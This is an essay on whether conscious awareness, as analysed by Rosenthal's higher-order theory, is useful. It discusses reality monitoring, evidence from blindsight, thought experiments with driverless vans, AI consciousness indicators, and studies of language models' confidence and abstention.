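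Carruthers thinks that evolution favoured mind-reading and that conscious experience came with it as a by-product. The uses of conscious experience may since have helped to preserve it, much as penguins now swim with wings that evolved for flight. This is close to Rosenthal's account of how thoughts became conscious, and the two disagree mainly about whether the by-product has become useful.

Rosenthal could reply that the man needs only thoughts about the desert. He has learned that there is rarely water in that valley on hot afternoons, and this belief can compete with his belief that there is an oasis ahead. That would work for an illusion he already knows, but less well for a woman whose new glasses make everything look slightly too close. If she realises this, she can allow for it on the stairs, at the kerb and when pouring tea. Otherwise she might have to learn about each separately.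 She may eventually adapt without thinking about it. Carruthers mentions people who wear lenses that turn everything upside down and, after moving around for long enough, see things the right way up again. But until she adapts, knowing how things look to her could prevent a fall.

A better reply uses Carruthers's own argument that people can distinguish appearance from reality without constantly having higher-order thoughts. The man needs to think about his experience only when the sight of the oasis reminds him of earlier disappointments. Carruthers means this as an objection to Rosenthal's theory, along with the objection about cognitive load. But Rosenthal already believes that most higher-order thoughts have little use, so he can agree with Carruthers and say that the useful thought about the mirage is an occasional act of introspection.

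This protects his claim about ordinary conscious perception, but not about introspection. When the man thinks about how things look to him, he is aware of his own seeing, and on Rosenthal's theory that awareness makes the seeing conscious. For Carruthers, the benefit is less direct, because the man's seeing was already conscious before he thought about it. Its being conscious was useful roughly because it meant he could think about his seeing if he needed to.

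### Deciding whether to go on thinking

The desert example is about perception, which Rosenthal's 2008 argument leaves out. Seli (2012), in *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory*, argues that being aware of one's *thinking* is useful because it enables people to reason about the act of thinking itself, including whether to continue with it. Seli agrees with Rosenthal that this awareness does not help people draw better conclusions, and rejects the views of Armstrong and Rolls, who thought that it helps people guide or correct their thinking.

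Suppose a woman is doing her tax return late at night. She notices that she has spent half an hour trying to make two totals agree and keeps coming back to the same idea, so she leaves it until the morning. Being aware of her thinking has not improved her reasoning about the totals. If she finds the mistake quickly the next day, that is probably because she has slept. But the awareness may have saved her from wasting another hour.

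Seli uses this kind of benefit to explain why people are usually conscious of complicated thinking. They have most reason to check their thinking when it is long and difficult, so awareness accompanies difficult thinking without improving the inferences. Seli adds that when a solution suddenly occurs to someone, they have usually done some conscious work on the problem, or at least consciously decided to solve it. Seli counts it as an advantage that this view fits the evidence that complex thinking sometimes goes better unconsciously. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce the best-known result of this kind, but Seli's proposal does not depend on it.

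Rosenthal can't easily dismiss the proposal. His own premises imply that the woman's thought that she is getting nowhere should tend to make her stop, even if she is unaware of it, so he can't say that she benefits only if she introspects.

Seli concedes that having a higher-order thought isn't useful unless people use it in their reasoning, and some of these thoughts may occur out of habit. Rosenthal could credit the benefit to the reasoning, but hardly any thought is useful by itself. Believing that it is raining won't keep people dry unless they also want to stay dry, and Rosenthal does not conclude that such beliefs have no function.

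He could more plausibly argue that the thoughts that help the woman are different from the ones that make her thinking conscious. Her current thought about the totals is conscious if she thinks that she is having it. To see that she is making no progress, she must also compare it with what she thought twenty minutes ago. Her thoughts about those earlier attempts do not make anything conscious now, because a higher-order thought has to represent a state as present. She might also realise from the clock and her crossings-out that she is making no progress, just as she could realise this about a colleague. Or some process might detect the lack of progress and make her bored, without representing *her* as thinking anything.

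So she could have stopped without being aware of her current thoughts, but she might not have stopped as soon. Someone who does sums in her head leaves no crossings-out, and boredom could make her give up a dull task that was going well. Seli's proposal seems to identify a real benefit, but it is harder to say how much of that benefit comes from thoughts being conscious and how much from remembering and assessing what one has done.

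One experiment suggests that monitoring oneself could be useful even when one is unaware of the relevant state. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, describe how people learned to choose actions for a reward. The best action depended on a pattern of activity that a scanner had just detected in their brains. Although they didn't know this, they learned to choose well within several hundred trials. People whose confidence better matched whether they had judged a direction of motion correctly also tended to choose better and earn more. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at monitoring themselves may differ in other ways. But if monitoring did help them, it helped them respond to something in their brains that they were unaware of, which would be a benefit of metacognition and not of state consciousness.

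### Deciding which signals to believe

Brain cells that normally respond to faces are sometimes active when there is no face. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, the philosopher Matthias Michel explains that visual cells can fire at random, stay active while someone remembers an object that has gone, or become active because someone expects to see something. A person who believed everything these cells signalled would often believe in things that were not there. Hakwan Lau therefore proposes that the brain has a mechanism that determines which signals are reliable. Lau's theory is higher-order because this mechanism assesses the person's own perceptual signals.

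Michel calls this mechanism the "discriminator", after part of a generative adversarial network. (Kawato and Cortese credit Samuel Gershman with comparing such networks to consciousness.) A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that learn by competing. In one designed to produce realistic pictures of faces, the generator makes pictures. The discriminator receives a mixture of photographs and generated pictures, and estimates the probability that each is a photograph. Training pushes its estimates towards 1 for photographs and towards 0 for generated pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator rates closer to 1.

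In Lau's theory, the brain's sensory areas correspond to the generator, since they can produce similar activity when a person sees a face and when they imagine one. The discriminator is a further mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, that classifies this activity by its source.

The comparison has limits. An engineer can label the photographs for the discriminator, but the brain's signals have no labels showing which came from outside. The brain has to use clues, such as how strong a signal is relative to the usual noise and whether it changes when the person wants it to. An engineer may also have no use for the discriminator once the generator works well, whereas in Lau's theory the brain has to keep using its own.

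According to Michel, the discriminator produces something like a computer pointer, which gives the address of stored information, rather than a copy of the perception. If activity at address 101 signals a red dot, the discriminator's output might amount to "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The system that forms beliefs can then look up what is at that address, and the person becomes strongly inclined to believe that there is a red dot. On this theory, the perception is conscious if and only if the discriminator sends such a pointer to the belief system.

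Lau writes in his 2022 book, as quoted in Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, that a conscious sensory state brings "the tendency to think that its content reflects the state of the world". The tendency can persist even when we know better, as when someone has measured two lines in an optical illusion and knows they are equal, but still feels inclined to think one is longer. Lau gives consciousness almost the opposite job to the one Carruthers gives it. Lau's mechanism inclines the man in the desert to believe in the oasis, whereas Carruthers has consciousness help him resist by letting him think about how things seem.

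### Evidence that the brain checks its own signals

Michel uses the theory to explain blindsight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the brain damage, noise in the visual system averages 0 and real signals average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The discriminator accepts anything above 2, so it accepts about 84% of real signals and 2% of noise. The damage then reduces all activity to a quarter of its former strength. Signals now average 0.75, and both standard deviations are 0.25. The patient's d′ is still 3, so he could guess as well as before. But if the discriminator's threshold is still 2, it accepts only signals more than five standard deviations above their average, so the patient will say that he sees nothing. Real patients usually lose some accuracy too, but the example shows how someone could keep useful visual information and stop believing what it indicates.

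The discriminator should also make the opposite mistake if it underestimates the noise. When visual cells are unusually excitable just before a trial, people more often report a stimulus that wasn't there. When asked to identify a stimulus, they also rate it as more visible and feel more confident, even when they are no more accurate. Rahnev and colleagues found that adding noise to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. These results fit Lau's theory, although they depend partly on ratings, which may not measure awareness well.

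The theory also predicts that people should stop seeing a real object if its signal looks like one the brain has produced itself. Researchers have used special contact lenses to project images that move with the eye, which objects in the world don't normally do. These images usually fade from view. A bright yellow disc can also disappear when it stays still in front of a rotating grid of blue crosses. One explanation is that the disc behaves like a blind spot or the shadow of a blood vessel in the eye, which people benefit from not seeing. Here the brain discards a signal from a real object, but the same process normally keeps people from seeing things that aren't there.

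Imagination is a harder case because it uses many of the same brain mechanisms as perception. In *Perceptual reality monitoring* (2022), Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming conclude that no single clue reliably separates the two, and suggest that higher-level brain circuits combine several. In experiments from 2021 to 2024, Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues studied people looking for barely visible stimuli. The combined strength of signals from imagination and from the outside world determined whether people judged something to be real and how confident they were. Someone who vividly imagines a faint line while looking for one should therefore be more likely to think that a line is there.

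This is good evidence that people do not automatically know which signals they have produced themselves, but weaker evidence for a *higher-order* mechanism. If people judge something to be real when the combined signal is strong enough, the brain may need only a threshold. In Schurger's model, a movement begins when brain activity crosses a threshold, and the person needs no thought about that activity. A defender of Lau's theory can reply that the brain must set the threshold according to how noisy its signals are, and so must represent something about those signals. The mistakes people make when their visual cells are unusually excitable support this reply, but a badly adjusted threshold could also produce them.

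Some evidence from the prefrontal cortex fits the theory better than it fits a simple threshold in the visual areas. Michel cites studies in which visual areas represented perceived and remembered items similarly, while prefrontal activity distinguished them. The shape of one prefrontal fold also differs between people with schizophrenia who hallucinate and those who don't. If hallucinations result from a faulty reality monitor, a working one is a large benefit.

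### Does the monitoring have to make anything conscious?

Rosenthal can accept that this benefit is large but deny that it comes from state consciousness. On his theory, a perception is conscious only if the person is aware of *herself* as having it. The message that signal 101 reflects the world is only about the signal. Michel thinks that the discriminator's output amounts to representing that one is currently seeing a red dot, but Rosenthal could say that representing this requires a further thought. If so, the discriminator could provide all of its benefit in an animal with no conscious states.

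This reply creates a problem for him, as his reply about monitoring desires did. If the monitor does not make perceptions conscious, he can't treat evidence for the monitor as evidence for his own theory. He would have to look for higher-order thoughts elsewhere in the brain, or show that the same brain areas produce both the monitoring and the thoughts.

Brown and colleagues suggest that metacognition may have evolved first, for reasons unrelated to consciousness, and that the brain later "recycled" the same mechanism to produce conscious experience. This history would fit the claim that being conscious adds little, because metacognition could be very useful even if conscious experience added nothing to it. They do not conclude that conscious experience adds nothing, and in their table they list Lau's theory as giving consciousness a function.

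Conscious imagination creates a further problem for Lau. A woman who pictures a new sofa in her living room to judge whether it will fit is conscious of picturing it, but doesn't believe it is there. When she consciously sees the sofa in the shop, she does believe it is there. Both states are conscious, so being conscious can't explain why she believes the sofa is there only when she sees it. The monitor seems to help her by distinguishing the two states.

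Fleming and Michel reply that the monitor classifies a conscious image as real to some extent, depending on how vivid it is, and that other information then overrides this impression. The experiments in which imagination and perception mixed give this reply some support, as does a link between unusually vivid imagery and hallucinations. But people do not usually have to stop themselves from acting as if the things they imagine were real.

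The sofa example is awkward for Rosenthal as well. On his theory, the woman has a higher-order thought that she is *imagining* a sofa when she is at home, and one that she is *seeing* a sofa when she is in the shop. She would be in trouble if she confused the two. He could say that some earlier process distinguishes the two states and controls what she believes, and that her higher-order thoughts only reflect the result. Unless he can show this, people seem to benefit from being aware of what kind of mental state they are in.

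### Seeing further on land

Fleming and Michel use reality monitoring to explain why conscious vision evolved, and they begin by arguing that conscious vision is slow. In one experiment, people watched a moving stream of paired vertical lines. In the first pair, one line was shifted slightly to the left or right, and people could identify the direction 75% of the time. But when a pair with the opposite shift appeared up to 450 milliseconds later, they did no better than chance. Fleming and Michel infer that the first pair had not yet become conscious, because otherwise the later pair would have come too late to affect how people saw it. They think conscious vision usually takes at least 350 milliseconds, though it may sometimes be faster. A fast baseball reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds, so he probably has to start his swing before he consciously sees where the ball is going.

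Such slow vision is useful only to an animal that has time to wait. Water scatters light, so a fish may not detect a predator until it is within one or two body lengths. Animals on land can see roughly a hundred times as far. After vertebrates moved onto land about 400 million years ago, some could notice a predator early enough to compare escape routes. In computer simulations by Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver, prey that planned survived more often than prey that followed habits, especially in moderately cluttered surroundings. An animal that imagines routes must not mistake them for what it sees, and it must decide when it has looked long enough. Fleming and Michel propose that a reality monitor solves both problems, and that conscious vision emerged with it.

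They cite a test of a blindsight patient known as GY. A striped pattern appeared high or low, and GY had to name the opposite position. He did this easily on his sighted side, but on his blind side he tended to name the actual position, and did so more often as the contrast of the stripes increased. Rosenthal's best explanation of Jacoby's task was that people avoid a word they have consciously seen because their perception of it is stronger. But in GY's blind field, a stronger stimulus made it harder to follow the instruction. Rosenthal can still say that GY's brain damage prevented his perception from producing a belief about where the stripes were. With that belief, GY might have been able to follow the instruction without being aware of seeing the stripes.

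Some evidence also supports the monitor's proposed role in ending a search. Monkeys with blindsight sometimes looked straight at a target on their blind side and then continued searching, perhaps because they had no signal that they had found it. Desender and colleagues found that people who are less confident look for more information. Fleming and Michel accept that there may be other ways to decide when to stop searching.

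The argument from speed is open to dispute. People may be briefly conscious of the first pair of lines, then lose that experience when the later pair arrives. Fleming and Michel reply that people can't identify the first pair even when they know about the effect and concentrate on it. But in some masking experiments by Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin, people did better when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they briefly had the information. In *Evolution, time, and the observer*, Browning and Veit (2026) use evidence about aquatic animals' senses to argue that consciousness may be older than the move to land, and that slow decisions may have been important in water too.

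Much of Fleming and Michel's account does not depend on a higher-order theory. A global workspace theorist could accept that conscious vision is slow, that it helps animals plan, and that planning became more useful on land. Fleming and Michel say that their account is compatible with any theory on which consciousness serves thinking that involves planning with a model of the world. They introduce a higher-order mechanism only in their claim about how the brain separates perception from imagination and decides when to stop looking. The brain might still need that mechanism even if conscious vision turned out to be fast, or fish turned out to be conscious.

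Herzog and Doerig, who helped run the experiment with the paired lines, raise a more basic objection in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*. They argue that reality monitoring and planning can both happen without consciousness, so consciousness might be epiphenomenal. If they mean only that some other system could do these things unconsciously, the objection is too strong, because animals may still depend on consciousness to do them, as Robinson and colleagues allowed. The objection has more force against Fleming and Michel's own description of planning. They think an animal comparing possible routes runs through most of them unconsciously, each in less than 200 milliseconds, and is conscious only of the picture of its surroundings on which it bases these plans.

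Rosenthal could say that this picture is a first-order perception and helps the animal plan because of what it represents. Fleming and Michel would answer that the animal can rely on the picture only because a higher-order mechanism has classified it as real. If that classification is what makes the perception conscious, consciousness has an important function. But if consciousness also requires the animal to be aware of itself as seeing, the mechanism could perform this function without making the perception conscious.

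## What the view implies for machines that monitor themselves

Someone who accepts Rosenthal's claim might conclude that engineers have little to gain from building AI systems that keep track of their own processing. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Being conscious adds little to what a mental state does.
2. Being conscious is a form of self-monitoring.
3. So self-monitoring adds little to what a machine can do.

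The first premise is doubtful, and Rosenthal's 2008 argument for it covers only thoughts and desires. The second is weaker, because Rosenthal himself rejects it. Armstrong comes close to accepting it, since he described awareness of one's own mind as a kind of scanning. So does Lau, who explains conscious perception by a mechanism that checks the brain's signals. But both think the monitoring is useful, so they would reject the first premise. The argument therefore has to take one premise from Rosenthal and the other from his opponents.

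### Monitoring and being aware

A student who notices that she is shaky on an exam topic and goes to the library is using metacognition. In 2026, Rosenthal described metacognition as the capacity to monitor and assess what one knows, and called higher-order awareness "plainly different" from it because each can occur without the other. People sometimes monitor thoughts they are wholly unaware of, as when a solution suddenly occurs to them. They can also be aware of a state without being able to assess it. He gives no example of this, but a man might be aware of a hunch that his sister is upset and have no idea whether his hunches about her are reliable.

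Monitoring may not require a representation of one's own mind. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, discuss a person who says whether a light appeared and then how sure she is. They call her second answer a second-order behaviour because it is about her first. But she might base her confidence directly on the evidence about the light, without representing her decision. They add, citing a study of skilled typists, that people can adjust what they do after a mistake without reporting that they made one.

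Fleming and colleagues distinguish whether someone's behaviour depends on her own performance from whether she represents her own cognition. Rosenthal's higher-order awareness requires more than either, because the person must represent *herself* as being in the state, and it must seem to her that she knows this directly.

Fleming and colleagues suggest that one benefit of metacognition is that it lets people represent that they do *not* know something. This benefit falls outside state consciousness, because someone who realises that she never learned a name has no memory of the name that a higher-order thought could make conscious.

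The distinction is harder to apply when someone has a name on the tip of her tongue. Asked for Mark Twain's real name, she may feel certain that she knows it and keep trying to recall it, so the feeling is useful. Calabi (2016), in *“Ancona?” Aha! that's her name! Tip-of-the-tongue experiences*, quotes a 2000 paper in which Rosenthal wrote that here "I must be conscious of the particular state that carries that information", though not of the name itself. Rosenthal seems to have changed his mind by 2012. According to Fleming and colleagues, he then held that the feeling does not make people aware of the memory, and used it to show how metacognition differs from higher-order thoughts.

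This change affects Rosenthal's claim about function. On the earlier description, people keep searching because they are aware of one of their own mental states, which looks like a benefit of higher-order awareness. On the later description, the benefit comes from metacognition. The later description may be better, since a memory that someone can't bring to mind hardly seems conscious. But if he counted every useful kind of self-knowledge as metacognition, nothing could show that higher-order awareness is useful. He has to decide what counts as awareness before asking whether it helps.

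One of Calabi's examples suggests that these two questions are separate. A woman trying to recall a surname remembers that it begins with A and that its owner is Jewish. She knows that Italian Jews often have the names of cities, and she infers from these clues that she must know the name, which turns out to be Ancona. Calabi uses the example against Rosenthal's 2000 definition, which excludes conscious inferences of this kind. The example also shows that the woman has as much reason to keep searching as someone whose certainty seems to come from nowhere. This supports Rosenthal's point that people gain little from their self-knowledge seeming direct, although his theory of consciousness requires it to seem direct.

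### Four vans at a red light

Suppose a driverless delivery van is approaching a traffic light in fog. Suppose too, for the sake of argument, that its classification of the light as red is a mental state, a kind of perception. The van could then combine monitoring and higher-order awareness in four ways:

- *Neither.* The camera system classifies the light as red and the van brakes. Nothing in the van registers that fog makes the classification unreliable.
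- *Monitoring without higher-order awareness.* A second network estimates how likely the camera system is to be wrong, and the van slows down when the estimate is high. Nothing represents the van as seeing anything.
- *Higher-order awareness without monitoring.* Whenever the camera system classifies a light as red, another component produces the representation "I am seeing a red light". It does this in fog and in sunshine alike, and never assesses whether the classification is right.
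- *Both.* The van represents itself as seeing a red light and also estimates that it may be mistaken. It checks the light with a second camera.

Engineers have been building machines like the second van for a long time. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* likens "critic" neural networks to a strategy it finds in the brain, where unconscious processes monitor the global workspace and interrupt if they detect a serious problem. Fleming and colleagues describe a model in which a second network receives information about how well the first is performing and uses it to report confidence. An even simpler van could slow down whenever its scores for "red" and "green" were nearly equal. It would act cautiously when it was likely to be wrong, without having a separate monitor.

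Some people will doubt that a label produced by a component of the third van amounts to awareness. Higher-order theorists have faced a similar doubt about people, known as the problem of the rock. Being aware of a rock does not make the rock conscious, so why should being aware of a mental state make the state conscious? Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the awareness has to represent oneself as being in the state, and a rock is not a state anyone can be in. But a person could think "I am metabolising bilirubin", which represents her as being in a state of her liver, and that state is not conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that people are probably not built so that states of the liver prompt such thoughts spontaneously.

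That answer is less helpful with machines, because an engineer can make almost any state of a machine trigger a representation of itself. A phone automatically registers that its battery is low, but few people would say that the low battery is conscious. Rosenthal can still exclude the battery, because the transitivity principle applies only to *mental* states and a low charge is not one. Whether the third van has a conscious perception therefore depends largely on whether its classification of the light was a mental state to begin with, which the van's label can't settle.

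Rosenthal requires that the awareness seem direct, but he allows it to rest on an inference that goes unnoticed, which makes the requirement easier for a machine to meet. So the component in the third van could infer what the camera system was doing from indirect signs, provided that the van did not also represent itself as making that inference.

### What should happen to performance

If Rosenthal's claim holds for machines as well as people, the second van should be safer than the first, because it slows down when it is likely to be wrong. The third van should be no safer than the first. The fourth may be safer than the second because it has an extra camera, but an otherwise identical van that used this camera without representing itself as seeing anything should be about as safe.

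More generally, adding the bare representation "I am in state *S*" to a system that already regulates itself should not noticeably improve its performance. A bare representation does not assess the state or give new information to the parts of the system that choose its actions. Rosenthal does not make this prediction about machines in his discussions of metacognition, but it follows from applying to machines the argument in Rosenthal (2008) that a thought's effects come from its content.

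There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Let *s* be everything that the van's controller already receives, and let *h* be the added representation. Since the van computes *h* from *s*, we can write *h* = *f*(*s*). Suppose the controller now chooses its actions by some rule *g* that uses both, so that

action = *g*(*s*, *h*) = *g*(*s*, *f*(*s*)).

The right-hand side depends only on *s*, so the controller could follow the same rule without receiving *h*. The best possible controller therefore does no better with *h* than without it.

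This argument proves less than Rosenthal would need. Real controllers are rarely the best possible, and being given *h* may save a controller from learning to compute it, just as people benefit from writing down a subtotal they could work out again. The argument also applies to monitoring, since a van computes its estimate of its own reliability from information it already has. So it can't explain why monitoring should be more useful than awareness. The reason has to be that an estimate of reliability gives a controller information it is likely to need and may not have worked out, whereas a controller that already has "the light is red" seldom needs "I am seeing a red light".

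The van would sometimes need it, though. Suppose other vehicles also send the van messages about lights ahead, and it is instructed to report only what it has seen itself. It then has to distinguish "I am seeing a red light" from "another vehicle says the light is red". Jacoby's subjects faced a similar task when they had to leave out a word because they had seen it. Rosenthal could reply that the van needs only a record of where each piece of information came from, such as "camera" or "radio", and that such a record doesn't represent the van as being in any state. This is plausible for a van, but the more its record resembles "I saw this", the less remains beyond the record for him to call awareness.

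Machines that work with people might also benefit from communicating how sure they are, which they can do without describing their own states. Fleming and colleagues report experiments in which two people judged the contrast of a visual stimulus and conferred when they disagreed. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than either person did alone, but pairs with very different eyesight did worse. The harm was smaller when they showed their confidence on a visual scale instead of talking. A van could similarly help its human supervisor by communicating its confidence, and a statement about the world, such as "that light is probably red", would be enough.

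The view gives engineers no reason to leave out self-monitoring. When Rosenthal argues that people can resolve conflicts between desires or solve problems without awareness, he sometimes relies on unconscious monitoring to explain how. He should therefore expect monitoring to be useful in machines too, and any gains that language models make from it (the subject of the next section) would not be evidence against his view.

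### Higher-order theories as a checklist for AI

Researchers who want to know whether an AI system might be conscious can't rely on what it says about itself, because it may have learned to talk that way from human writing. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed examining how the system works instead. They derived 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness, assuming as a working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They consider a system more likely to be conscious the more indicators it has, but don't treat any single indicator as decisive. Butlin, Long and colleagues defended the same general method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

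Four of the 14 come from higher-order theories, mainly Lau's:

- The system's perceptual processes are noisy, or can generate their own content, so that it has something to check.
- It monitors its perceptual representations and distinguishes reliable ones from noise.
- It has a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and strongly tends to update its beliefs according to what the monitor finds.
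- It represents qualities such as colours in a smooth "quality space", where similar qualities have similar representations.

The third indicator requires monitoring that guides action. A system with this indicator will usually cope better with noise than one that doesn't use its monitor's output, so we should expect systems with more of these indicators to be more capable at some tasks. But this would not show that consciousness makes them more capable, because the indicator is useful by definition, much as access consciousness is useful by Block's definition.

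A more sophisticated version of the second van could have all four indicators, although nothing in it represents the van as seeing a light. The third van would lack the second and third indicators because it monitors nothing, but if its classification of the light is a mental state, it comes closer to what Rosenthal's theory requires. Using the indicators to test for consciousness in Rosenthal's sense could therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

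This is a problem only if Lau's monitor and Rosenthal's awareness are different things, and Weisberg and Rosenthal are unsure whether they are. They point out that Lau's mechanism does not fully represent the first-order state, so it may not make anyone aware of that state, and that Lau does not endorse the transitivity principle. But they are also tempted to read Lau's theory as describing how the brain implements higher-order thoughts, and they say it is unclear what would settle the question. Inspecting every part of a machine may not settle it either, because an engineer can read all the numbers in a monitoring network and still have to argue about whether they represent "this signal is reliable" or "I am seeing a red light".

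### Agents that lost their self-model

Engineers can, however, remove part of a machine and see what changes, which is rarely possible with people. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) reports doing this with small simulated agents that moved around a grid. In the first experiment, each agent had a workspace of four memory slots and a "self-model", a network that received no direct information about the grid. Its input was 89 numbers describing the workspace, the agent's other memory, the action the agent was inclined to take and how uncertain the agent was.

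An agent saw one of two cues, obscured by noise, and went to one of two places to show which it had seen. On half the trials, it then gave a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the agent was right and lost one if it was wrong. A lower confidence counted as declining the bet and scored nothing.

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points, then tested each with its self-model intact and with the self-model's output replaced by zeros. Accuracy hardly changed, at 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without, but without it the agents' confidence was no longer related to their accuracy. Phua measured this relationship by the AUROC, the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance.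 Phua compares the result to blindsight.

The agents did the task equally well after losing their self-model, which is what Rosenthal would predict, but Phua's design also explains the result. The part of each agent that chose its actions read the workspace directly and bypassed the self-model, so removing the self-model could hardly make the actions worse. Phua says openly that this arrangement was meant to leave performance intact.

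The loss of useful confidence was also partly built in. The part that produced the confidence rating took its input only from the self-model. When that input was all zeros, it gave nearly the same rating every time, about 0.54. If confidence never varies, every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC has to be 0.50. Phua calls the overall result a double dissociation, but that would require a second kind of damage that harmed performance and spared confidence. The other damage Phua tried, removing the workspace, also reduced the AUROC to about chance.

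The intact agents' score of 0.92 was not guaranteed in this way. They had learned to predict fairly well when they were likely to be right, though Phua had trained them to do so with feedback on whether their intended answers were correct. Replacing the self-model's content with noise or shuffling it also reduced the AUROC to about 0.50, so the specific content mattered too.

Measuring only accuracy also ignores the use of confidence in deciding whether to bet. An agent that always gives a confidence of 0.54 bets every time. With 88.2% accuracy, it scores 0.882 − 0.118, or about 0.76 points per bet. An equally accurate agent that declined only the bets it would have lost would score about 0.88. The intact agents benefited much less. In a related test they declined only about 4% of bets, so they could have saved at most about 0.04 points per bet. Still, a self-model can raise an agent's score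 without making its answers more accurate.

The experiment is also not quite about Rosenthal's theory. Phua describes higher-order theories much as Rosenthal does, but then tests them by how well confidence tracks accuracy. Phua's training taught the self-model to support a judgement about whether the agent's next answer would be correct, and nothing required it to represent the agent as seeing a cue. So these agents resemble the second van, and removing their self-model takes away monitoring. To use the result as evidence about higher-order awareness, one has to assume that the two are the same, which is the premise that Rosenthal rejects. (Phua does not think that the agents are conscious.)

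In a later experiment, Phua tested whether agents could remember two cues while random noise disturbed their workspace. Agents with a workspace but no self-model fell from 100% accuracy to 75% when the noise was about 4% as large as the normal variation in the workspace. Agents with a self-model still scored above 80% when the noise was 50% as large. The standard version of these agents did use the self-model to choose actions here, but they remained just as robust when Phua switched it off and let the actions depend directly on the workspace, so self-monitoring may not explain their advantage.

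The agents therefore did not need the self-model to filter out the noise during the test. Phua attributes their robustness to how they were built and trained overall. Their training included judging their own decisions, which may have led them to store the cues in a form that noise disrupts less. If so, self-monitoring helped the agents while they were learning, and they kept the benefit after losing the self-model. An experiment that removes a monitor from a fully trained system would miss such a benefit, because the system keeps what it learned with the monitor's help.

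## Whether self-monitoring makes language models more capable

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, it scores 80 − 60 = 20. Now suppose the model can decline to answer for zero points, and it withholds 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. It then scores 75 − 15 = 60. The model has become more useful to anyone for whom mistakes are serious, even though none of its answers has improved.

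To choose which answers to withhold, the model needs an estimate of how likely each one is to be right. If that probability is *p*, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is above 75%. The model can follow this rule without representing itself as believing or doubting anything. Rosenthal distinguishes metacognition from higher-order awareness, so he can accept the whole gain in score without attributing any of it to higher-order awareness.

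The model's confidence also has to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that got 80% of its answers right and gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated. But it would answer every question and still score 20, because its confidence would be the same whether an answer was right or wrong.

### Acting on confidence

Language models' confidence tracks their accuracy to some extent, though they are often overconfident, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026). One measure in the survey, the M-ratio, compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given the model's sensitivity on the task (d′). A ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. One study measured small models' confidence by the probabilities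 they assigned to their answers, and found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. Another asked leading models to state their confidence as a number, and found ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92.

The comparison is rough because these studies used different models. But in the second one, more than 75% of the stated numbers were one of three values, which suggests that models have better information about their likely mistakes than they put into words. Better reasoning doesn't guarantee better monitoring. Liu and colleagues describe digit-manipulation experiments in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made their confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

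Whether models act on their confidence is a separate question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts. When it had to pick one of four options, it got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option, to decline to answer, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It then got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined to answer the other 56.6%.

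Under the scoring rule from the example above, which Kumaran and colleagues did not use, GPT-4o would have scored −45.2 per 100 questions when it had to answer and −10.2 when it could abstain. Much of this improvement comes from answering less often. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have brought the score to about −19.6, so choosing which answers to withhold added roughly 9 points. A model that never answered would have scored higher still, at 0. If the rule had deducted only one point for a wrong answer, abstaining would have lowered the score from 27.4 to 16.6.

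GPT-4o seems not to have fully used the information it had about which of its answers were right. On a separate set of questions, the probabilities it assigned to its answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90 (0.50 is chance). If it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, it should have been right on about nine in ten of them, but it was right on 69.1% of those it answered. The instructions may partly explain the gap, because they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, when all of them had one.

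In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a stated level. It withheld answers too often. When its confidence was 80%, it withheld about half its answers even though the stated level was 46%.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and compared its average activity on 25 where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with that on 25 where the preference was weaker. The model abstained on only 7.0% of new questions when they added this difference to its activity, and on 66.5% when they subtracted it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 53.7% to 59.2%.

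This shows that something in the model's activity controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the answer alone. The difference Kumaran and colleagues added also reflects how strongly the model favoured the option to abstain, so adding it may just have steered the model away from that option. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence, but their measure of this shift also includes the model's confidence in abstaining.

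The researchers also found some evidence of a more reflective kind of monitoring. In a separate run, they showed each of four models its own earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be right. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict which answers the model would withhold, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Abstention may therefore depend on a separate assessment of the answer as well as on the strength of the evidence for it. But that assessment could be "this answer is probably wrong", which is about an answer rather than a mental state, so these results don't require a higher-order thought in Rosenthal's sense.

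All four models are well behind the best current ones, which may use their confidence better.

### Knowing when to stop

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and sometimes repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues describe a method that detects signs of reflection in the reasoning and stops the model once the reasoning seems sufficient. This made the reasoning almost 35% shorter with very little loss of accuracy. Another method stops the model when cycles in its internal activity suggest that it is repeating itself. This shortened the reasoning and improved accuracy.

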